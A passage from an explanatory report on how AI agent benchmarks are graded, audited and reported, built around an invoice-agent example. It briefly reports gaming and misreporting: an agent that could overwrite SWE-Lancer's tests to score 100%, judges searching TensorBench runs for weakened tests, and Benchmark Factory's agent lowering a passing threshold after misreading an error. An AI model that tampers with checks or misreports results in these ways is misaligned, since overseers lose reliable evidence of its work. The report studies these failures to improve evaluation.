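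Part of this difference arises because τ-bench grades the final database, so an extra cancellation will nearly always cause a failure, while an extra lookup doesn't change the database. The counts also miss some errors, such as a refund for the wrong amount. A wrong refund may also start with the agent misreading a policy, a mistake that only takes effect when the agent changes the record.

The finding is still useful, because the mistake starts to harm the company when the agent changes a record. Such actions made up only about 14% to 18% of the steps, so Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard that asks the user to confirm each one, which interrupts about one turn in six. With this safeguard and two other measures that help the agent keep track of its instructions, Qwen3-Thinking's airline pass rate rose by 28% in relative terms. The team tested the confirmations on a simulated user, and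 a busy clerk might approve requests without reading them.

A pass rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that leaves 36 invoices in the queue and one that posts 36 invoices wrongly. Clerks can see the unposted invoices waiting and post them themselves. The wrongly posted ones look finished, so someone has to find them before correcting them. The vendor could show the difference by reporting how many times the agent changed a record and how many of those changes were wrong.

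### Data leaks during ordinary requests

An agent can also cause harm without changing any record, by reading or sending information it shouldn't. The 12 office tasks that Baek and colleagues designed for the AI safety institutes in Singapore and South Korea test this with ordinary requests and no attacker. They cover five kinds of risk, illustrated here for the invoice agent:

| Risk | Example for the invoice agent |
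|---|---|
| Failing to recognise sensitive data | It copies a bank password from a file into its report |
| Misjudging the audience | It sends one supplier's prices to another supplier |
| Breaking a data policy | It emails a document marked "internal" to a supplier |
| Using more data than necessary | It retrieves every supplier's bank details to check one account |
| Going beyond the task | It opens payroll records while looking for an invoice |

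The institutes left irrelevant material in the agents' environments to make the tasks realistic. A code repository, for example, held unrelated files and old versions. What an agent saw therefore depended on what it opened. The two institutes built their test environments independently. None of the three agents they tested completed every scenario both correctly and safely.

An agent that fails early can look safe because it never reaches the point where a leak could happen. If it never sends the email, it can't put a password in it. Baek and colleagues mark such criteria as not applicable and leave them out of the safety score. Suppose two agents each make 20 attempts at a task that ends with an email:

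| | Emails sent | Emails with a leak | Safe attempts, out of 20 | Safe emails, out of those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 8 | 2 | 90% | 75% |
| Agent D | 20 | 4 | 80% | 80% |

Agent C looks safer if every unsent email counts as safe, but it leaks more often when it sends one. Eight emails are too few for a reliable leak rate, so Baek and colleagues also track how often a criterion was not applicable. In ShellBench, by contrast, an agent that delivers nothing may fail its safety criteria. Safety percentages from the two tests therefore aren't comparable, even for the same agent.

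### Cost, time and checking per successful task

Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the pass rate gives the cost per success. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at an estimated $1.10 each, or $1.76 per success. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19 each, or $0.31 per success. Qwen 3.8 Flash cost about $0.06 per success, but it failed 63% of attempts, and someone would have to find and redo those. The estimates use list prices for tokens and leave out server and grading costs.

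Running time can differ just as much. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Grok 4.6 passed 59.0% of tasks and took 12 minutes on average, while Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5% and took 102 minutes. That is about 21 minutes of running time for each task Grok passed and almost three hours for each task Qwen passed. The delay hardly matters for work that runs overnight, but it would matter if a customer were waiting.

For office work, people's time may cost more than the agent's tokens. Suppose a clerk needs m minutes to process an invoice by hand and h minutes to check one that the agent has processed, and redoes every failure from the beginning. With a pass rate of p, the average time per invoice is

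h + (1 − p) × m.

The agent saves time only if h is less than p × m. If an invoice takes six minutes by hand, the clerk's average time in minutes would be:

| Time to check one invoice | Office A (92%) | Test suite (82%) | Office B (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 minutes | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 minutes | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

With five-minute checks, office B would be better off without the agent. With two-minute checks, both offices save a good deal of time, and cutting the check to one minute would help office B as much as raising the pass rate from 75% to about 92%. An agent that lists the purchase order and receipt it used could be more useful to the office than a slightly more accurate one that doesn't. These figures assume that the clerk catches every error and that a failed invoice takes no longer to process than a new one. The second assumption is optimistic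 if the agent has already paid the invoice.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. Many offices would probably choose something in between, such as checking only the invoices that the agent marks as doubtful.

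How well this works depends on how well the agent recognises its own errors. Suppose the invoice agent marks 50 of the 200 invoices as doubtful, and these include 30 of the 36 failures. If each check takes two minutes, the clerk would spend 280 minutes on checks and corrections, compared with 616 minutes to check all 200 invoices and correct every failure. Six wrong invoices would go unnoticed, and whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much those six cost the company.

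## How are test suites audited, and how good are the audits?

Nearly a third of Terminal-Bench's tasks still had faults after its developers' own checks. Audits look for such faults by examining the test suite instead of the agent. Auditors check whether the parts of each task agree, submit work that they already know should pass or fail, or recheck the grader's verdicts on real attempts. AI models now do much of the reading and can make mistakes, so audits have error rates too.

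### A checklist for auditors

Zhu and colleagues, whose do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help auditors find such faults. It rests on two conditions. Under task validity, an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill under test. Under outcome validity, the grader passes a trial if and only if the agent did the task. Each "if and only if" can fail in two directions:

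| Condition | Fault | Example for the invoice agent | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task validity | A skilled agent can't do the task | The environment has no purchase order to compare | Too low |
| Task validity | An unskilled agent can do the task | The correct entry is already in the ledger to copy | Too high |
| Outcome validity | The grader fails completed work | The grader rejects "Acme Ltd." because the key has "Acme Limited" | Too low |
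| Outcome validity | The grader passes work that wasn't done | The grader never checks which supplier was paid | Too high |

UIUC Kang Lab's published *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 20 items on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting. Which outcome items apply depends on the grader. If the grader compares databases, the auditor checks whether the answer key includes every end state a successful agent could reach, and whether the grader also checks records the agent should have left alone. For a judge model, the auditor asks for evidence of its accuracy and its agreement with people. The task validity items cover whether the agent is isolated from the answers, whether someone has verified that each task is solvable, and whether the suite includes a program that completes every task automatically. The reporting items include confidence intervals and the scores of trivial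 agents.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some flaws inflated scores and others lowered them. SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without doing any of the tasks. In OSWorld, changes to websites after the benchmark's release broke 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

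The checklist gives one point for each item satisfied, so the total doesn't show how large the errors are. SWE-Lancer didn't isolate the agent from the tests, and that fault alone made its scores meaningless. WebArena failed at least two items, but Zhu and colleagues estimated that its scores were at most 5.2% too high. Auditors have to measure the effect of each fault by experiment. When Zhu and colleagues tested CVE-Bench, for example, they noticed that agents always succeeded at one kind of attack. The agents could reach the target server through a shortcut in the test network, and closing it cut their success rates by 10%.

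### Using AI models to read every task

Experts need a lot of time to apply a checklist by hand. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Auto Benchmark Audit, that uses AI agents to do similar work.

One agent first downloads the benchmark's code and data, then writes a script that splits every task into the same parts, such as the instruction, the reference answer, the tests and the environment. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, then audits each task in a fresh session. It reads only these parts in static mode, while in trajectory mode it also reads transcripts of agents that attempted the task, along with their test results.

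The auditor looks for three types of issue. An instruction issue is missing, ambiguous or misleading information. An environment issue is a conflict between the task and the files or tools provided. An evaluation issue is an incorrect answer key, or a test that is too strict, is too lax or checks the wrong thing. To rate severity, the auditor imagines giving five experienced developers only the instruction and judges whether most would produce work that passes the tests.

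| Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 (none) | The instruction is sufficient and the tests are fair, even if the work is hard |
| 1 (minor) | A competent developer could find out what the tests require, but only with deliberate effort, and some would choose another reasonable reading |
| 2 (major) | No amount of expertise would make up for what the instruction leaves out, or the tests check something different |

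For every issue, the auditor must cite the relevant files, explain the harm and suggest a fix.

Wang and colleagues ran the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major issues in 25.7% of tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. Major issues affected 14.1% of coding tasks, 20.6% of tool-use tasks and 38.4% of professional tasks. The professional tasks come from only eight benchmarks, and one benchmark about oil and gas accounts for nearly a third of the flagged professional tasks. Without it, the professional share would be about 31%. Rates also vary widely between individual benchmarks. The audit found major issues in 80 of 220 GDPval tasks, but in none of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench.

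*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler system, BenchGuard. It gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grading code and the environment settings in a single prompt, and asks for contradictions among them. BenchGuard sorts faults into four categories: the reference solution (three subcategories), the grader (five), the instruction (three) and the environment (three). Unlike Auto Benchmark Audit, it separates wrong answer keys from faulty tests.

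Comparing the parts of a task can reveal faults that are hard to see in any one of them. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one instruction told the agent to use a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. Another asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, while the grader searched for the drugs' ordinary names. Both tasks had been through several rounds of human review. BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them.

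### How often a flagged task is really broken

An auditor's precision is the share of its findings that are correct, and its recall is the share of all real faults that it finds.

Wang and colleagues checked a trajectory audit of Terminal-Bench 2 against repairs that the benchmark's maintainers had made without seeing the audit. They identified 21 separate issues in the repairs. The audit had found 14 of them, for a recall of 67%, or 81% if partial matches count. Of the 24 audit findings in the comparison, 58% matched one of the maintainers' issues, or 71% with partial matches. The true precision is probably higher, because the maintainers' list was incomplete. When reviewers checked 11 findings on tasks that the maintainers hadn't touched, they fully agreed with eight. They also fully agreed with 73% of 56 major findings from the static audit of 12 benchmarks, and at least partly agreed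 with 91%.

Suppose 16 of the invoice agent's 200 tasks are broken, and an automated audit has a recall of two-thirds and a precision of 73%. It would flag about 15 tasks, 11 of them broken and four sound. Deleting all 15 would remove four sound tasks and leave five broken ones in the suite.

A flag is therefore a reason for someone to look at the task. The auditor correctly flagged a question about a painting in MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images. The painting was Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, made for a convent in Florence, but the answer key listed a royal palace. In another case, the auditor objected that a grader accepted only a link to one user's personal copy of some software, although the instructions asked for an official source. The auditor rated this a major issue, but the human reviewer disagreed.

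The severity threshold also affects the result. On SWE-Bench Pro, the static audit found major issues in 12% of tasks, far below OpenAI's estimate that about 30% are broken. Including minor issues raises the audit's figure to 31%, though the two audits may not have flagged the same tasks. The same auditor can also reach different conclusions with different evidence. On average, only 53% of the tasks rated major in trajectory mode were also rated major in static mode.

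*SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes two audits that flagged mostly different tasks. In the first, an AI model compared instructions, tests and reference solutions, and flagged 161 tasks. The second examined failed runs by four agents and flagged 54 tasks, only 15 of which the first had also flagged. In one of the tasks, agents were supposed to use a folder's name as a fallback. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample".

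The best independent check of BenchGuard uses BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of the tasks and corrected 24 separate issues. The best single model exactly identified 13 of these issues (54%), and five models together identified 20 (83%). The five models produced 383 findings in total, of which 272 didn't match an expert correction. Tu and colleagues sorted through those 272 in less than an hour and considered 24 of them strong, but these were repeated reports of five problems. The five-model audit cost less than $15.

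One of those five problems was a reference solution that silently dropped two samples. All five models reported it, but the experts had left it uncorrected, which is evidence that AI auditors can find faults that experts miss. The 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench are weaker evidence of recall (the share of faults an audit finds), because the list came from BenchGuard's own audit and leaves out any faults BenchGuard missed.

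When Wang and colleagues dropped every task flagged with a major or minor issue, average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82.2% on the full Terminal-Bench 2, 87.7% without the tasks that had major issues, and 90.8% without those that had minor issues as well. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but one lower-ranked system rose eight places and another fell eight.

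The rise shows that agents did worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest. This could be because the flagged tasks were faulty or because they were hard, so the rise doesn't prove that the flags were right. In trajectory mode, the auditor could also see which attempts had failed, so Wang and colleagues checked whether it was flagging tasks just because agents had failed them. They found that it had also flagged many tasks that agents passed.

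### Expert review of the verdicts

Auditors can also review verdicts on real attempts. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) reviewed verdicts from a system at Meta in which an AI agent builds coding benchmarks from the company's past code changes. A judge model grades each attempt by comparing it with the change Meta's engineers made.

Three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts on 30 tasks. They rated 40 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed an agent for not guessing details that were in the original change but missing from the task description, such as the priorities of items in a list.

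The engineers judged none of the grader's passes to be wrong, but this is weak evidence that it never passes incorrect work. They could see its reasoning, which may have persuaded them, and only one engineer reviewed each task. At most 53 of the verdicts were passes, and finding no errors in 53 is compatible with an error rate of about 5%. Shahidi and colleagues also tested the grader by submitting only half the files from correct changes, and it passed between 8% and 28% of these submissions. Some of the ones it passed may have been adequate without the missing files, but probably not all.

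Benchmark Factory accepts a new benchmark only if stronger models score higher than weaker ones and no score is extremely high or low. Shahidi and colleagues showed why the second condition is necessary by testing a deliberately bad grader that read only the agent's account of its work, not the code. It ranked the stronger models above the weaker ones in all five comparisons but passed 90% to 96% of the attempts, so a plausible ranking is poor evidence that individual verdicts are right.

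### Why auditing only failures raises the score

The number of trials that an agent really did correctly is

recorded passes − false passes + false fails.

An auditor who reviews only failures can find false fails but not false passes, so any correction raises the score. In the earlier example, experts overturned 3 of the invoice agent's 36 failures and 4 of 40 passes sampled at random from its 164. If they had reviewed only the failures, the vendor would have raised the score from 82% to 83.5% (167 of 200). Reviewing both gave a best estimate of 75%, so the failures-only audit would have moved the score further from the truth even though every correction was right.

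In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, the task writers explained why GPT-6 Astra had failed their tasks. Reviewers then checked about 60 attempts and found correct work that the graders had rejected. The review was meant to catch overly strict grading, which task writers may use to make their tasks look hard, but it couldn't show how much bad work had passed.

Zanoli and colleagues also audited only failures, but when they tested their corrected grader, engineers checked 15 table columns that both the old and new graders had accepted. The engineers agreed with all 15 verdicts. With so few columns, the share of false passes could still be as high as 18%.

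An audit that looks only for false passes is biased toward lowering the pass rate, because it can't find correct work that was marked as failed. In *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark in which agents can add and edit tests, two judge models examined all 1,393 runs for signs of cheating, such as weakened tests or empty changes. They found enough signs that *TensorBench* treats the pass rates of Qwen3 (22.1%) and Gemini 3.1 (31.7%) as loose upper limits.

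BenchGuard's audit didn't start from failures, and the repairs that followed raised some scores and lowered others. On the repaired ScienceAgentBench, the success rate of one small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 6.5% to 8.2%. The score of a further-trained version fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on a different measure.

### An audit the vendor could run itself

The vendor of the invoice agent can begin before the agent attempts anything, by submitting work whose correct verdict it already knows. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, used this method to check benchmarks' official graders before treating their verdicts as correct. On τ²-bench, for example, they submitted an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. For one invoice task, the submissions might be:

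| Submission | Correct verdict | If the grader disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution written by a clerk | Pass | The task may be impossible, or the grader too strict |
| A second valid solution that differs in form | Pass | The grader accepts only one right answer |
| Nothing at all | Fail | An agent can pass without working |
| The reference solution without its last ledger entry | Fail | The grader accepts unfinished work |
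| The reference solution with one wrong amount | Fail | The grader doesn't check the amount |

Zhang and colleagues also deleted individual checks from a grader to see whether any submission's verdict would change. If none does, the submissions have never tested that check. The vendor should also run the grader several times on the same work, since a verdict that changes can't be right every time.

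Next, two people who know the work should each read the instruction, the policy and the records, and write down the result they think is correct. They shouldn't see the answer key or each other's answers. If they disagree, the instruction is probably ambiguous. If they agree with each other but not with the key, the key is probably wrong. An automated audit can run at the same time to suggest tasks for closer inspection. At Wang and colleagues' average of about $0.60 per task, auditing the whole suite would cost roughly $120.

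After the agent has run, the experts should review a random sample of passes as well as failures, mixed together and with the verdicts hidden. The 36 failures are few enough to review in full. If the experts check about 60 randomly chosen passes and find no errors, the vendor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of passes are false. The vendor might also have them review all 12 passes on requests that the agent must refuse, because a false pass there could hide an improper payment. That would overrepresent this category in the sample, so the vendor should estimate the errors in each category separately before adding them up.

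Each repair should go into a new, numbered version of the suite, with a note of what changed and why. Wang and colleagues warn that a developer could inflate its score by choosing which flagged tasks to exclude, so they published the evidence for every finding. The vendor should also keep the agents' finished work so that it can be regraded if only the grader changes. If the instruction or environment changes, the agents have to do the task again. Shahidi and colleagues hadn't stored the agents' code changes, so they had to rerun the models before they could test other graders.

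The vendor must test every agent in the comparison on the corrected test suite. Zanoli and colleagues audited only one agent's failures on ELT-Bench, but they reran two agents on the corrected version. The audited agent had led by 22.7% to 20.2% on the original, but both scored 32.5% on the corrected version. If they had updated only the audited agent's score, it would have appeared to lead by 12 points.

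### When the auditor makes the same mistake as the agent

Suppose the invoice agent's instruction is to enter "the invoice total", which the company's clerks enter without tax. The AI model that wrote the answer key assumed the total included tax. The agent makes the same assumption and passes. An AI auditor that also makes it will find that the instruction, key and result agree and will report nothing, although a clerk would notice the error immediately.

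Auditing models differ in which problems they detect, so using several helps. In BenchGuard's audit of BIXBench, GPT-5.4 reported seven cases in which a judge model was biased towards one way of solving the task, and the other four models reported none. But all five missed an ambiguous use of the term "frequency ratio", which experts had corrected.

Agreement between auditors can therefore be misleading. If two auditors work independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total number of faults:

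total ≈ (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both.

Ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping by multiplying the two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. The same formula can estimate how many faults a test suite contains after two audits. If one auditor finds 12 faults in a suite of invoice tasks, another finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimate is 15. Together they have found 14, so about one should remain. But if the suite has ten more faults that neither auditor can recognise, the formula still gives 15. Two similar models are likely to find the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low.

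People should check some of the cases on which AI auditors agree. In a study by Dong and colleagues, two AI judges agreed on 76 failed trials. The researchers had people review only 30 of them and accepted the judges' verdict on the other 46. *TensorBench* has a separate rule for cases where the agent and one of the judges use the same model.

An AI auditor can also misinterpret a fault it finds. While building one of Meta's benchmarks, Benchmark Factory's agent saw that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0%. The cause was an invalid model name in the settings, but the agent concluded that the model was weak and lowered the passing threshold from 80 to 60. The benchmark was accepted, and the team later had to withdraw it. Shahidi and colleagues now require a check that the runs worked before anyone interprets a score, and a person reviews every acceptance.

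Auditors, whether human or AI, cannot find some faults by only reading the files and transcripts. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found one such fault in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of clinical work. A tool reported that it had saved a record when it had saved nothing, and the grader accepted the tool's message as proof, so the transcript looks like a success. To catch the fault, an auditor has to run the tool and check the database.

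## What should a report of a pass rate disclose?

The vendor of the invoice agent may learn from an audit that some passes were false and some tasks unfair, but a buyer who reads only "our agent passes 82% of tests" won't know this. The buyer also can't tell how many tasks there were, which version of the agent attempted them or whether anyone outside the company was involved. Each missing detail makes a particular misreading more likely.

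| What to disclose | For the invoice agent | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Suite version and test date | Version 3, October 2026 | Scores on different versions of the suite are comparable |
| Model, harness and tools | The exact version of each | The score applies to whatever the product runs on today |
| Limits on time and spending | Ten minutes and $1 per task | The agent would do as well under tighter limits |
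| Tasks and trials in each category | 20 requests to refuse, one trial each | The agent gets 82% of every kind of work right |
| Pass criterion | Every check on the ledger and messages must succeed | Partly finished work counted as a pass |
| Grader and its measured errors | Code; experts overturned 4 of 40 passes | Every recorded pass was correct work |
| Excluded tasks and reasons | Five, all removed before the first trial | The score covers every task the vendor wrote |
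| Confidence interval | 76% to 87% | A rival with 84% must be better |
| Baselines | 60% for an agent that posts every invoice unchecked | All 82 points reflect skill |
| Known defects | Three tasks omit the cost centre | Every failure was the agent's fault |
| Who ran the test and who paid | The vendor did both | The test was independent |

Testers also need a rule for trials that reach the time limit. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each query after 120 seconds and counted timeouts as wrong answers, to reflect real use. Another tester might attribute the timeouts to a slow server and drop those trials. If eight of the invoice agent's 36 failures were timeouts, dropping them would raise its score from 82% to 85% (164 of 192).

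Comparing a score with a baseline can change how good it looks. An agent that posted every invoice unchecked would pass the 120 routine tasks and score 60%. An agent that did nothing would pass all 20 tasks that call for a refusal, unless the grader required a reply. The vendor's agent passed only 12 of those 20, and a company worried about improper payments would want to know that doing nothing would have scored higher on them.

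### How existing guidance compares

The reporting part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published by UIUC Kang Lab, is for people who release a benchmark. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, Canada's federal industry department, is for anyone who tests an AI system. The two overlap less than one might expect.

| Item | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | ISED |
|---|---|---|
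| Suite version and date | Plans for updating the tasks | When the dataset dates from |
| Model, harness, tools and limits | Whether the benchmark tests a model or an agent framework | Version, prompts and any settings that could affect the result |
| Tasks and trials per category | Not mentioned | Kinds of task; whether the test represents one attempt or many |
| Pass criterion | How the measured outcome relates to the ability under test | The measure, its formula and the reason for choosing it |
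| Grader and its errors | Size of the effect of unavoidable flaws, such as errors in the answer key | The judge's version and prompt, and how far people checked its verdicts |
| Excluded tasks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Confidence interval | Yes | Yes, for almost all evaluations |
| Baselines | Human experts and trivial agents | How other models scored |
| Known defects | Efforts to fix them, their likely effect and how to read the results | Caveats, limitations and sources of systematic error |
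| Who ran the test and who paid | Not mentioned | The evaluator's relationship with the developer or deployer |

Neither asks about excluded tasks, although the vendor could raise its score by four points just by dropping the tasks with a failing tool.

Benchmark developers often fail to meet the checklist too. For eight of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, the developers didn't acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation. When flaws are impractical to remove, Zhu and colleagues recommend checking a sample of tasks and reporting how much the flaws could change the score.

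The 2025 rules for τ²-bench's public leaderboard required anyone submitting a result to run every task in the retail, airline and telecom domains, keep the agent's and the simulated customer's models and settings unchanged throughout, and hand over the transcripts. A developer therefore couldn't skip the hard tasks or switch to a more helpful simulated customer halfway through. The rules cover only entries on that leaderboard, so a company can still advertise a score it never submitted.

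The third part of NIST's draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, covers analysis and reporting. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses each practice in it. Practice 3.1 covers statistical uncertainty, 3.2 covers sharing evaluation details and data, and 3.3 covers qualifying claims based on the evaluation. Under 3.2, the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing each task's result as well as the average, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

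If a report gave the result for each task, readers could see which tasks are missing, re-weight the categories to match a particular office, and compare two agents task by task. ISED warns that models scoring 83 and 87 out of 100 may be no different because their confidence intervals overlap. That caution is sensible when readers have only the two totals, but a paired comparison of the individual results could still show a real difference.

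The Princeton researchers, whose reliability measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, want NIST to go further. They ask for reports to include the variation between runs on each task, the worst outcomes as well as the average, and whether the score is meant to support use with or without human review. They also found that benchmark errors can distort measures of an agent's confidence in its own work more than measures of its accuracy. When they removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. An agent that is 95% confident in correct work has a squared error of 0.0025. If the answer key is wrong and the grader fails that work, the squared error rises to 0.90, and the agent looks badly overconfident. A vendor that publishes confidence scores should therefore say whether those scores include tasks with known defects.

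A second NIST document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). If 60% of the variance in the invoice agent's results comes from differences between tasks, as in the earlier example, its 82% pass rate is uncertain by about 3.4 points as a measure of performance on these 200 tasks, and by 5.3 points as a measure of performance on similar ones. A buyer needs the second, wider interval. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so "significantly better" means little unless the vendor says which accuracy it measured.

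NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. In tests of 22 language models on three sets of questions, this method often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it relies on more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to state. None of the three sets tests agents at work, so it is unclear how much the method would help a vendor of office agents.

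### Evaluation cards and shared formats

Researchers have proposed many standard forms for reporting results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 earlier formats and tools, and reports that most of the reporting formats remain proposals. Mustahsan and colleagues' suggestion that cards include a measure of consistency between runs is also still a proposal.

Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for test results, is in use and has converters for several common testing tools, including Inspect AI. Evaluation Cards is a working website that combines the database with descriptions of benchmarks and models. It covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models, contributed by 30 organisations. Many of these results come from converted files and copied leaderboards, so their number doesn't show that vendors have started to write their own reports in the format.

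The website flags missing details in each result. A reproducible result must state the temperature and the maximum output length, and for agents also the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Reuel and colleagues found at least one of these details missing from 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and the limits were always missing. Some developers may have published the details in documents that the pipeline didn't capture, so these figures may overstate how often developers failed to disclose them.

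The largest gaps were in results that developers reported themselves. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported a model's result on the same benchmark, the developers' entries included none of the basic details needed to reproduce the result, and the outside parties' entries included only 16.6% of them on average.

Readers can rarely check one organisation's figure against another's, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the website's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold ignores sampling error, so chance explains some of these differences. Others may come from different harnesses or settings, but readers can't tell if nobody recorded them.

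### What is binding and what is voluntary

All the guidance described so far is voluntary, and the part most relevant to agents is unfinished. NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its list of updates from early December shows no final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover tests of agents, for which it refers readers to the NIST draft, a protocol from METR and the Princeton work on reliability.

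The European Union's AI Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, but only if the Act classes the system as high-risk. Under Article 15, the instructions for use must state the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used. Article 13 adds that the instructions must cover the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The provider must also keep dated and signed test reports in its technical documentation, which the authorities can ask to see.

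Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which in the workplace include screening job applicants, deciding on promotions or dismissals, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring performance. The annex also covers some office work that affects customers, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting the price of life and health insurance. A listed system may not count as high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. An agent that ranks CVs would normally be covered, but the invoice agent and an agent that refunds online orders aren't on the list.

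These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A second group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes full effect. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. Companies can therefore expect to face much the same duties later. The Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not cover accuracy.

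| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, on benchmark evaluations | Initial draft; comments closed in March | No |
| NIST AI 800-3, on statistical models | Published in February 2026 | No |
| NIST AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework | Initial draft; comments closed in October | No |
| NAAIMES best practice | Published in July 2026; excludes tests of agents | No |
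| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Version 1 published | No |
| EU AI Act, accuracy of Annex III systems | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 | Yes |

Even for high-risk systems, the articles on accuracy don't expressly require providers to report a confidence interval, the number of trials or a list of excluded tasks. A provider might comply by reporting a figure that a statistician would find uninformative. A company buying an invoice agent has no such law to rely on, but it can write the disclosures it wants into the contract.

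### "Our agent passes 82% of tests", rewritten

The vendor could replace its one-line claim with a paragraph like the following. The details are invented, and the expert review comes from the earlier example.

> In October 2026 we ran version 2.1 of our invoice agent once on each of the 200 tasks in version 3 of our test suite. It passed 164 (82%; 95% interval for similar tasks, 76% to 87%): 114 of 120 routine invoices, 28 of 40 exceptions, 12 of 20 requests it should have refused and 10 of 20 tasks with a failing tool. The agent used the September 2026 version of its model in our standard harness, could read and change the ledger, purchase orders, receipts and messages, and had ten minutes and $1 for each task. We counted timeouts as failures. To pass, the agent had to leave both the ledger and the outgoing messages in the state specified in our answer key. Code graded every trial. Accountants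 then rechecked all 36 failures and a random 40 of the passes without seeing the verdicts. They overturned 3 failures and 4 passes, so we estimate that the agent did about 75% of the tasks correctly, with a plausible range of 65% to 80%. On this suite, an agent that posts every invoice unchecked would score 60%, and one that does nothing would score 10%. We removed five tasks before the first trial because their purchase orders were missing, and none afterwards. Three of the remaining tasks don't name the cost centre needed to pass; the agent failed two of them, and all three count towards the score. No supplier in the suite offers discounts or bills in a foreign currency. We chose the mix of tasks, and it may not match yours. We wrote the tasks, ran the test and paid for it, including the accountants' time.

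The paragraph is about 300 words long. Unlike the original sentence, it lets a buyer re-weight the four categories for its own office, see that the agent approved or mishandled eight of 20 improper requests, and ask why the accountants rejected a tenth of the passes they saw.

The vendor also has a reason not to publish it. A rival that publishes "82%" without details will look better than a company that admits to 75%, even if the rival's agent is worse. Buyers can remove much of this disadvantage by sending every supplier the same questions and treating a missing answer as a reason for doubt.

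### Cost, secrecy and length

Most of the items take almost no effort to report, because the vendor already has them. The evaluation harness records versions, limits and results, and the vendor knows who paid. Measuring grader error takes more work. If an accountant needs ten minutes per trial, rechecking 76 trials takes nearly 13 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a product that pays invoices, but it might be too much for a tool that sorts newsletters. ISED accepts that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms evaluators must fill in by hand have not been widely adopted, so they try to extract the information automatically.

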